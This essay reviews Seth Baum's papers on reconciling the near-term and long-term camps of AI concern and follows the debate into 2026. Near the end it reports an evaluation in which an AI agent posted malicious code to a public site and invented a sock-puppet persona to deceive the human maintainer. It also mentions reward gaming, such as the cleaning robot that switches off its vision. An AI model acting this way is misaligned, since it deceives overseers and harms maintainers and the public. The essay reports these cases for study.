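# Seth Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on near-term and long-term AI

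## The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

Seth Baum, who studies the risk of global catastrophe, is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank he founded with Tony Barrett in 2011. The institute works on threats such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2016 and 2020, Baum wrote three papers about a dispute among people who worry about AI. One camp wanted attention on near-term AI, meaning AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building without a major research breakthrough. The other wanted attention on long-term AI, meaning AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum thought the two camps could work together, and each paper suggests a way.

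Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, asks how to make AI developers want designs that benefit society. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing the division between these factions with one between people who develop AI for society's benefit and people who develop it for its own sake. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, suggests the period between the near and the long term as common ground. The 2017 paper went online in September 2016 and the 2018 paper in June 2017, so Baum was writing while the argument in the press was still recent.

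Baum entered the dispute with some ties to the long-term side. Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on discounting (how much less weight to give to costs and benefits far away in space or time), and a $100,000 grant in 2015 from Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project to study safe paths to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Baum counts among the advocates for attention to long-term AI, also paid for part of the work on the 2017 paper. Baum has been an associate editor of *AI & Society*, the journal that published the first two papers, since 2016. He says that the reconciliation paper takes neither side, and it mostly reads that way despite his ties to the long-term side.

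### How the dispute arose

Worry about long-term AI is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could improve itself, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good and Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, expected human-level machines soon.

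The promised machines did not arrive, and the field went into a slump now called an AI winter. Most researchers stopped trying to build general intelligence and turned to narrow AI, which handles a single domain. Baum traces the near-term camp to this retreat. "Mainstream AI" came to mean building narrow systems and, according to Baum, rejecting grand claims about AI's future. A minority kept working on general intelligence, and a few writers, including Ray Kurzweil, kept the subject before the public. The preference for near-term AI therefore began as researchers' response to the field's broken promises, and concern about AI's effects on people became a further reason for it later.

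Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, then began to work very well. This gave near-term AI real uses and problems, and made dramatic forecasts sound less far-fetched. At about the same time, in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly expressed alarm. By that December the media were "buzzing" with the idea of an existential threat, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Researchers who had spent their careers living down the old predictions disliked this attention.

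Baum does not think the backlash is unique to AI. He cites Cynthia Selin's 2007 study of nanotechnology, a field where a mainstream majority also pressed for attention and funding for existing and near-term work at the expense of transformative work.

### The exchanges Baum was answering

The most famous line in the dispute came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A Martian colony might one day be crowded and polluted, with people dying, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Ng saw no realistic path from current software to anything malevolent, and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he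 said machine translation systems had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people. He repeated the Mars comparison that May to Caleb Garling of *Wired*, in *Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015), and Baum cites this version.

Baum reports Ng as saying that future AI is as *unimportant* as crowding on Mars, but Ng's claim was narrower. He granted that the problem might be terrible when it came, but denied that anyone could do useful work on it yet. "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," he said in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*), though he did not want to sit on one himself. He worried instead about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years.

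In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI may already be doing. She wrote that developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that sort people and choose which advertisements they see. One of her examples was software used to evaluate criminals in the United States, whose racial bias led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. In the closing lines, which Boing Boing excerpted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator", but that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". That October, she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research*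 (Crawford and Calo 2016) that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the real risks of deployed systems.

A dispute over a survey followed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, arranged a one-question survey asking 193 fellows of the field's main professional association when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows answered, of whom none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

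The AI researcher Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey and was displeased to be counted among the unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close, and added that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

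Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about the survey, since a forecast of when something will arrive cannot show that it will be harmless. Etzioni conceded little of substance in his reply, though he apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. But the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, and denied only that it was urgent. Baum's summary, that Etzioni thinks AI more than 25 years away deserves no attention, makes his position sound more absolute than it was.

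Ng, Crawford and Etzioni all wanted people to talk less about superintelligence, but for different reasons. Ng's argument was about whether work now could help, Crawford's was about whose suffering counts in the debate, and Etzioni's was about when superintelligence might arrive, so a reply to one does not answer the others. AI researchers were on both sides of the dispute, which was not simply between them and philosophers and celebrities. Russell was among those concerned about superintelligence, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) listed others, including David McAllester, who thought it inevitable that machines would come to design better versions of themselves.

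### Why each side thinks as it does

Baum distinguishes *presentists*, who hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, from *futurists*, who hold that it should go to radically transformative long-term AI. He says some experts accept both claims and a few may accept neither. His account of what underlies the dispute is based on reading the two camps, watching them and talking with them. He did not survey anyone, so his account is best read as an informed sketch.

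On this account, some futurists simply want to build artificial general intelligence. Shane Legg called it the field's "grand dream" in a 2008 dissertation, and a small community still pursued it even though the work had little immediate use. They tend to believe what the researcher Ben Goertzel calls the core hypothesis of artificial general intelligence, that creating a mind with broad scope differs in kind from creating a narrow system. If that is true, improving narrow systems will not produce a general one, and somebody has to work on it directly.

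Other futurists come to the subject through ethics, and their interest in AI itself is almost incidental. They start from the principle that all human lives count equally, and extend it to people not yet born, who could far outnumber those alive today. Some kinds of AI could change the course of civilisation for all of them, by killing everyone or by remaking the economy. These futurists therefore think such AI deserves attention even if its probability is small and it is decades or centuries away. They weigh it mainly against nuclear war, global warming and anything else that might alter the whole future, and hardly at all against near-term AI.

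Baum acknowledges that this can look harsh. Someone who is a futurist on ethical grounds may set aside the biased sentencing in Crawford's op-ed because its effects on the distant future are probably small. Baum notes the irony that the same principle of equality leads people both to oppose racial bias and to neglect it.

The ethical argument, as Baum states it, has a gap. He writes that transformative AI is worth attention as long as its probability is above zero. But high stakes and a nonzero probability justify work only if the work can change the odds, which Ng denied. Dafoe and Russell had at least the start of an answer. The danger, they wrote, comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated that problem clearly in 1960. A problem that someone can state that precisely is easier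 to work on than overpopulation on Mars, though it doesn't follow that anyone in 2016 knew how to make progress on it.

Baum thinks presentists start from practicality and like working on systems that exist. They see speculation about future machines as untestable and so outside normal science; "the future is so uncertain", as Ng told *Wired*. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that researchers avoided human-level AI for fear of losing respectability, and some resent any mention of the subject because they remember earlier hype and disillusion. Many also think of social consequences as someone else's job. Baum cites the US National Science Foundation, which judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". Scientists win grants and publications through intellectual merit, and they often treat broader impacts as the lesser criterion. When presentists do take up social questions,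 they choose urgent ones, and policymakers are glad to listen because voters and politicians also care most about the near term. Many speakers at a series of White House events on AI in 2016 asked for this near-term emphasis.

All this describes Ng rather well but Crawford badly. From the first line, her complaint was the moral one that powerful people were discussing a hypothetical harm to themselves while others were already being hurt. She was not defending the respectability of computer science. Baum notes that many AI researchers share her concerns, but he attributes their choice of issues to an interest in a certain type of AI, which they then apply to society. Critics like Crawford surely start with the social issues and come to AI from there. Baum's omission of this motive matters because a presentist who worries about respectability might relax once long-term AI looks like proper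 science, while someone with Crawford's objection would have no reason to.

### The first versions of Baum's answer

Baum was working on a more general form of the problem before the AI quarrel peaked. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of the very distant future, thousands to billions of years away. He then asks how useful that argument is in practice, given that most people don't act on it. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years from now at 8% a year. Compounded, those rates make one life today worth about 87 lives in 20 years or about 2,200 in a century, and similar rates would give lives a million years from now almost no value.

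So Baum looked for other motives. Most of the catastrophes on his list could happen fairly soon, so preventing them helps people alive now. Many precautions also have what climate policy calls co-benefits, which are benefits unrelated to the catastrophe. For example, energy-efficient buildings save money whether or not the owner cares about the climate. Planners can also make precautions part of their existing work, as when a town includes storm surge protection in its ordinary urban planning. Baum judged that these motives could support action against a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", but he had no quantitative estimate and listed one as a task for future research.

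AI gets only a few lines in the paper, and they are among its weaker ones. Baum suggests that concern about other technologies could drive general regulation that would also cover AI, which is sensible enough. He also suggests that an AI "friendly" to humanity would help with other social problems, and so would appeal to people who don't fear AI. But that benefit would come only after someone had built such an AI and made it safe, so it gives a presentist in 2015 very little reason to care.

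The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a better version on October 6, 2016, about two weeks after Etzioni's article. In it, Baum (2016) quotes both Good and Crawford and argues that choosing between their concerns would make sense only if near-term and long-term AI were fundamentally distinct issues. He thinks they overlap, and his best example is technical. A military may want a drone that kills terrorists without killing civilians, and people may one day want a superintelligence that trades on the stock market without physically attacking anyone. In both cases, the designer gives a machine one goal and needs it to avoid harmful side effects while pursuing it. How to do this was an open research problem for AI of every kind, so the presentist has a reason to fund the work today.

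Baum also finds that near-term and long-term AI overlap in policy. In his account, computer science had less of a tradition of dealing with government than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, and libertarian views in the technology industry widened that distance. High private salaries also kept experts out of public jobs. A government that hired people who understood self-driving cars would be better prepared for later forms of AI.

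The *Bulletin* article is more optimistic than the paper it grew from. In 2015 Baum had identified a separate class of measures that require large sacrifices and that only concern for the far future could justify, such as giving up a dangerous technology altogether. AI was one of his examples, since giving it up would mean losing large benefits. The article omits this class and ends by urging readers to tackle both problems. Presentists and futurists have good reason to stop arguing over projects that serve both their aims, but they would still have to settle how to divide money and talent among all other work.

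Baum's first priority, ahead of technical research and policy, was to change the norms of the AI community. He wrote that too many researchers were building AI for its own sake, and that while this continued, people worried about near-term or long-term AI faced "an uphill battle". The paper he had put online the month before is about how to change those researchers' minds.

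## Baum's case for changing what AI developers care about

A safe AI design benefits society only if developers choose to build it. In a 2017 paper covering both near-term AI and superintelligence, Baum considers two ways to get them to do so. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and grant conditions, are imposed by outsiders and work whether or not developers want beneficial AI. Intrinsic measures make developers want it. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic, but Baum argues that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because developers' attitudes can determine whether a rule succeeds.

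### Rules and the reactions they provoke

Extrinsic measures are either constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which encourage or discourage them. A constraint that works guarantees the beneficial design. But designers can push back because it limits their freedom and implies that they would rather build something else, as *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes in summarising Baum's argument. Somebody then has to check compliance and punish offenders.

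Incentives leave developers a choice, so they may cause less resentment than constraints, but Baum warns that they can still cause plenty. He notes that environmentalists in the United States proposed pollution taxes to appeal to industries that did not want constraints, and that industry largely managed to avoid the taxes too. Incentives are also weakest against the kind of AI that futurists fear most, because a fine on a finished product deters developers only if somebody can collect it, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to do so.

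How people react to a rule can matter more than the penalty for breaking it. Baum notes that laws requiring people to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. He also gives an example of a rule that could backfire, a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag. Some people believe it would lead to more flag burning, because burning a flag would become a protest against government repression of speech. This is plausible but untested, since the United States has never adopted such an amendment. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) take Baum's worry to be that AI researchers would look for ways around regulations.

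The dog law is a favorable example for Baum, though, because anyone in the park can see the mess and the owner, cleaning up takes a minute, and most owners already agree that they should do it. Outsiders can seldom see how a company designed its AI system, and a safer design may delay the company by months. Baum's advice to think about reactions before writing a rule is sound, but a regulator would still have to work out which reaction to expect.

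### Making developers want beneficial designs

Baum's dedicated intrinsic measures include social norms, respected messengers, framing and stigma. Everitt, Lea and Hutter list several of his suggestions. Researchers who openly favour safe AI can form groups and hold conferences, so that caring about safety comes to seem normal. They can enlist allies such as car manufacturers and the military, who want safe systems and have funding that AI researchers want. Baum also suggests that they avoid describing AGI as a winner-take-all race, which implies that someone will win, and stress that developers who neglect safety to go faster will probably build something very unsafe. He advises treating AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assuring them that focusing on safety does not threaten their jobs.

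Some of this is hardly intrinsic. A researcher who builds a safer system because the army is paying for it has responded to an incentive, whatever they later come to believe. Baum concedes that incentives and intrinsic motivation overlap in the case of social sanctions, which he classes as an incentive that carries a social penalty and can also cultivate a norm.

Baum also suggests using cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their stated beliefs. Researchers would say publicly that they care about safe AI, others would remind them when they fell short, and the discomfort might lead them to believe what they had said. He cites a 1992 experiment in which Dickerson and colleagues found that swimmers at a university took shorter showers if they had signed a public appeal to save water and then answered questions about their own wasteful habits.

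Baum drew most of his evidence from other fields, mainly environmental psychology, and none from experiments on AI developers. He acknowledges that there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so he used examples from subjects that people had studied more. Those findings may not carry over, because an AI developer may have an employer who wants a product released quickly, whereas nobody pays a swimmer to take long showers. Baum sensibly concludes that people who want to promote beneficial AI should study the social psychology of AI researchers. Much of that work was still undone four years later, when *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, listed questions for the two camps to investigate together. These included whether codes of ethics change programmers' decisions and whether companies correct a faulty product after someone publicly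 names it.

### Societalists and intellectualists

In the 2018 paper, Baum applies the same idea to the quarrel between presentists and futurists. Because both factions include people who care about AI's effects on society and people who mostly care about the AI itself, he proposes grouping people by that difference instead. *Societalists* hold that AI should be developed for its effects on society, and *intellectualists* hold that it should be developed for its intellectual merit. A societalist can still do intellectually ambitious work. Baum sides with the societalists because he thinks everyone, including scientists, has a responsibility to help society. He admits that not everyone accepts this and leaves a fuller defence for elsewhere.

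The new societalist faction would work together to spread its norms among AI researchers, do technical research that helps with AI of every kind, and press for policies that do the same.

On norms, Baum quotes Stuart Russell, who wanted the field to stop "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for the consequences part of how practitioners define their work. As a tactic, Baum advises starting with near-term issues such as discrimination, military robots and the safety of medical AI. Most AI researchers work on near-term systems, and they can see that these issues matter without believing in a speculative machine. The general public may be similar. Existential risk was the weakest theme in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the Centre for Future Generations' message test with 1,063 people.

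Baum gives two reasons why futurists could gain from a campaign about medical software. The simpler is that norms last. If long-term AI ever arrives, it will first become near-term AI, and researchers who are used to asking about social effects will ask about its effects too. As comparisons, he cites the durable norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and the slow rise of interdisciplinary research in universities. But these examples were chosen after the norms had survived, and most of them had the support of laws and mass movements. The content of a norm also matters, since a habit of testing software for racial bias will not by itself prompt anyone to test whether a system resists being shut down.

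His other answer is that ethical reflection widens people's concern. Societalists are likely to think about which impacts matter and why, and some may come to care about future generations, as many futurists did. This could happen, but reflection can also lead the other way. Crawford had plainly thought about whose suffering counts and concluded that existing harms come first. Baum claims only that "some portion" of the recruits would become futurists, and doesn't estimate how large a portion.

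The technical case is stronger. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could earn the reward by switching off its vision. The paper describes the problems in terms of near-term systems, but Amodei told an interviewer that they apply equally to long-term AI, which makes the distinction unnecessary. He also said that people from both camps had praised the paper. A presentist can do this research without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

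On policy, Baum repeats the *Bulletin* article's point that governments need AI experts. Scientific societies already place engineers in government through temporary fellowships, and he wants permanent posts as well. He hopes that strong societalist norms would lead some experts to accept the lower salary because it is the right thing to do. To keep policy relevant as the technology changes, he follows the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses in suggesting general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Both factions could accept this wording and still disagree about which design it requires.

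### Rewriting Crawford

At the end of the paper, Baum rewrites the opening of Crawford's op-ed to show how the new dispute would sound. He replaces her "hand-wringing" over superintelligence with "intellectual triumphalism", in which prominent people celebrate AI as a major intellectual achievement, which distracts from the problems it creates for society. He keeps her line about inequality at work, at home and in the courts, and adds medical products, self-driving cars and military uses, and then, "looking further into the future", some chance of an existential threat.

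Each side loses something in the new version. It mentions the existential threat only as a possibility at the end of a list, and it omits Crawford's sentence about the sexism and racism that developers build into algorithms. The biggest change is to her claim about funding. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, whereas Baum writes this about research into the science of AI. He has turned her complaint about a rival cause into a complaint about computer science, but a foundation with one grant to give still has to choose between auditing sentencing software and studying superintelligence.

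Baum does not claim to settle that choice. He expects societalists to go on disagreeing about which impacts to focus on, calls this normal ethical and political debate, and says they can look for shared interests, trade favours and compromise, as politicians do. He thinks the best opportunities need no sacrifice from anyone. He also expects a larger societalist faction to help both agendas: "a rising tide lifts all boats". That may be true of the number of researchers who care, but if most recruits work on near-term issues, as his own tactics imply, futurists benefit only through his two mechanisms. The realignment gives the factions a reason to stop attacking each other's existence, but they would still have to decide how to divide a budget.

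### Agreeing without the same reasons

Two later proposals depend less on people's motives. In a short 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for more attention to the connections between the two sets of issues. They argued from links between the problems themselves, rather than mainly from a shared attitude as Baum does. Stix and Maas, who took up their call, give examples. Surveillance, job automation and military AI may all become more disruptive as systems improve, and how society handles them will affect how vulnerable it is to more advanced AI. If so, futurists have reason to work on these problems even if they still care mainly about the long term.

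Stix and Maas's own proposal is the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent, and they say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI policy, for example, one person may want researchers to be more careful about publishing their work because criminals could misuse a language model, and another because of long-term risks from the open development of advanced AI, but both can support the same publication rules. Such agreements might also be possible on limits to military AI and action against disinformation.

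Stix and Maas also argue that if the two camps treat policymakers' attention as a fixed quantity and fight over it, policymakers may start to see them as interest groups and trust neither. They cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 cemented a caricature of the field. They contrast this with the scientists who agreed on concrete goals for limiting missile defences and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three or so historical cases cannot show that unity caused the success, but the warning is reasonable, though it applies less well to money, which can run out.

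Stix and Maas are more careful than Baum about how cooperation can fail. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may break down without warning when AI changes, or cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI development, and mistake it for a policy. Baum's rule about choosing the more beneficial design has this fault. Stix and Maas would tie each agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, which makes their proposal more usable for people who already work on policy. But it does little to achieve Baum's main aim, which was to change the minds of developers who don't care about policy.

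### Commercial competition

Baum argues against intellectualists, who build AI because it is interesting. That choice of opponent has aged less well than his choice of allies, because many of the people who now decide what gets built work for companies that need to sell it. A developer who builds AI for profit is neither an intellectualist nor a societalist. The 2018 paper mentions the private sector mainly in connection with its excessively high pay.

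Caring more may not change what a company does if it is afraid of losing to competitors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) presents this as a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices, and credits the point to Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), suggests adding social, economic and legal incentives, and observes that a developer might want such an incentive to commit itself to good behaviour. In Baum's summary, extrinsic measures such as rules are generally built on the premise that developers *don't* want beneficial designs. In a race, however, the developers who do want them have the most to gain from a rule that binds their competitors.

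Baum's papers contain part of an answer. He recommends combining extrinsic and intrinsic measures, expects developers with societalist norms to resist good policy less, and advises against talking about a winner-take-all race. By 2026, however, leaders of the competing companies had accepted much of the warning and were still competing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that they voiced the same fears before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted more priority for safety research. It is easy to say you want more safety research, so the survey doesn't prove that societalist norms prevail, but a lack of concern no longer looks like the main obstacle.

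### Whether well-meaning developers help

In proposing to recruit more caring researchers, Baum explicitly assumes, "quite reasonably, one would think", that pro-societal efforts tend to be productive and not counterproductive. He doesn't test this assumption, and in the autumn of 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began to argue about it in public.

On September 9 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined mainly for its reputation for safety. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, writes that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested and still called the company's safety work sincere. He objected to the race, saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, agreed. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*,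 wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, asked others to follow. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio names Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, among the leaders who have often spoken about the risk and done too little. In 2018 Baum had used Amodei's research as his example of work that everyone could support. If Bengio is right, someone can do that research well and with good intentions, and still end up running one of the companies in the race.

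The letter from Bengio, an AI developer, is also some of the best evidence for Baum's claims about psychology. Bengio says that motivated reasoning kept him from facing the possible harm of his life's work until ChatGPT appeared and "the cognitive dissonance became too much". By his account, colleagues' arguments had failed to change his mind for years before that. He then used several of Baum's methods to persuade other researchers. He is a respected messenger, he writes to "the researchers I trained", and he says that he isn't passing judgement on those who stay. But he asks researchers to quit, whereas Baum would have told them that safety does not threaten their jobs.

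Bengio concedes part of the case for staying, which is that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. A year earlier, Joe Carlsmith had acted on a more hopeful view of such work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character and constitution of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Somebody will write that constitution, and it seems better if the author is someone who worries about getting it wrong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed, endorsed Coxon's warning. In the post that Antonin quotes, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, says the company is trying its best, and admits that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies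 are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought such public agreement from current staff set this resignation apart from earlier ones.

Another argument for staying is that insiders could raise the alarm at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to doubt this. Companies will probably keep the most important information for senior staff, and an insider gets only one chance to speak. Coxon's resignation drew more than 115 million views even though he was not senior, but he was warning about the whole race. Someone who wanted to report that a particular system had become dangerous would need to be at the company to see it.

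Baum's assumption is most believable for what a developer controls, such as whether a system's design avoids side effects or what its constitution contains. It is much less believable for the speed of the race, which no single employee controls and which talented employees may increase. Bengio's advice also has a drawback. The people who follow it are the ones who care most, and if they all leave, their former employers will more closely resemble the indifferent field that Baum set out to change.

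## The medium-term hypothesis and events since 2020

In his first two papers, Baum tried to reconcile the near-term and long-term camps but kept those labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers used them for four different choices: whether to study current or much more advanced AI (capabilities), whether to look at effects on society soon or much later (impacts), whether to stick to well-understood issues or take on speculative ones (certainty), and whether to concentrate on very large effects (extremity). Each is a matter of degree, and a researcher can be at the near end of one and the far end of another.

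Near-term AI could have long-term impacts. For example, software that treats people unfairly today could make inequality lasting, or even irreversible. If the field is divided into two camps, neither may study such impacts. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can also hide what people disagree about. Etzioni based his argument on a survey about when superintelligence would arrive, but according to Prunkl and Whittlestone, his real disagreement with Bostrom was about whether work on its risks was important and feasible now.

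Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Baum's 2018 definitions of the two camps and classify both as being about capabilities, so his definitions are at least consistent. They give Miles Brundage as an example of muddled definitions, because he defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. They are less fair to Baum when they say that nobody had explored why researchers' priorities differ, since much of his 2018 paper is about that.

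Baum submitted *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society* about a week after the conference where Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper. He cites them without discussing their dimensions, but gives a longer list of ways to separate the near, medium and long term: by date, or by the AI's feasibility, capability, impacts, urgency, or how certain people are about it. He uses feasibility to define near-term AI, which developers must have a clear path to, and capability to define long-term AI, which must reach human level. Medium-term AI is whatever falls between the two.

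This answers about half of the objection. Baum explains which dimensions he uses and why: presentists such as Ng talk about feasibility, and futurists such as Good talk about capability. But like Brundage, he measures the two ends on different scales, which has some odd results. The US Air Force plans to fly its 1960s B-52H bombers through the 2050s. Today's AI, if installed in one, could still be running then and would still count as near-term. Baum acknowledges this case. A more awkward case is human-level AI that developers already know how to build, which would be both near-term and long-term, with no medium term before it. That seemed remote in 2020, but some forecasts made in 2026 describe something close to it.

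Baum's definitions also give little weight to the unfair software. He counts only the effects that each period's AI has on society in that same period. He recognises that counting effects on later periods too would make near-term AI look more important, but he doesn't count them.

### A period both camps might care about

The idea of studying the medium term came from Edward Parson's group at the UCLA School of Law, as Baum acknowledges. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) described a wide gap between research on immediate problems and research on existential risk. In their account, near-term AI supports or replaces decisions that people and organisations already make, such as those of a doctor or a court. Medium-term AI is still largely under human control but works on a larger scale, and might coordinate economic activity that no single company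 manages today.

Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, attributed the neglect of medium-term AI to academic habits. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are often comfortable with speculation, so they are drawn to the long term. Researchers in most other disciplines disapprove of speculation and study the present and the past. Baum quibbles with their definitions, since AI arguably already operated on a large scale and long-term AI need not escape human control. He agrees, however, that researchers had neglected the medium term.

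Baum adds the medium-term AI hypothesis, which is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues around it are important from both presentist and futurist perspectives. In its empirical form, the hypothesis is that presentists and futurists do think the period is important, or would if they reflected on it. In its normative form, it is that they *should* think so, given what they value. Baum says the empirical form ultimately matters more, because he wants to bring actual people together, but he argues mainly for the normative form. He reasoned from what presentists and futurists had written and did not consult any of them.

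Presentists like problems that are feasible, certain and urgent, and futurists like extreme capabilities and consequences, so the medium term might have enough of each to interest both groups. The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* expresses this hope, calling the next 5 to 15 years a possible "sweet spot" in which effects are close enough to prepare for and not yet too late to change. But the hypothesis could easily be false, because the medium term might be too uncertain for presentists and not extreme enough for futurists. Baum calls this a "dead zone". He sketches both outcomes as a falling curve of presentist interest and a rising curve of futurist interest, which either overlap or leave a gap. He says he had no particular basis for the shape of the curves.

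Baum thinks the outcome depends on continuity. If today's techniques, or the social problems they cause, persist until somebody builds human-level AI, presentists would recognise their own concerns in the medium term, and futurists would care about it because it shapes what comes next. If everything changes on the way, neither group has much reason to be interested. Baum thinks a long medium term would probably have less continuity, and that presentists are unlikely to care about general AI that is 500 years away. He allows for an exception if AI needs just one more breakthrough, which takes decades while little else changes.

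Baum's example is a weapon that selects and fires on targets by itself. Much of the debate about such weapons concerns whether they can tell enemy combatants from civilians. Baum says that near-term AI can't do this adequately but medium-term AI might, so a presentist who worries about civilians today has a reason to think about medium-term AI. A futurist might care because the same weapons could contribute to an arms race towards long-term AI. The argument for presentists is convincing, but the one for futurists also requires competition over weapons to lead to competition over general AI, which Baum presents only as a possibility.

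Relying on continuity also invites the objection that the more the near term resembles the long term, the less anyone needs a separate medium term. Baum himself argued in 2016 and 2018 that work on today's problems already serves both camps. His best reply is that nobody can tell which of today's designs and institutions will last without studying the years in between.

Baum left out AI techniques, saying that computer science was not his expertise. This is a large omission, since the persistence of techniques is one of his two routes to the hypothesis, but some evidence has appeared since. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot that switches off its vision, and later helped develop a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that AI systems were learning to game this kind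 of grading. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. The agent then created a second persona, posing as a user, to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

The robot and the agent have the same basic fault of pursuing the measure of success at the expense of what people wanted. A presentist can object to malicious code on a public site, and a futurist can worry about the same behaviour in a much more capable system. This is decent support for the hypothesis, though it shows only that a problem has lasted, not that any solution will. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, called the training method a temporary band-aid.

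### Baum's four areas, six years later

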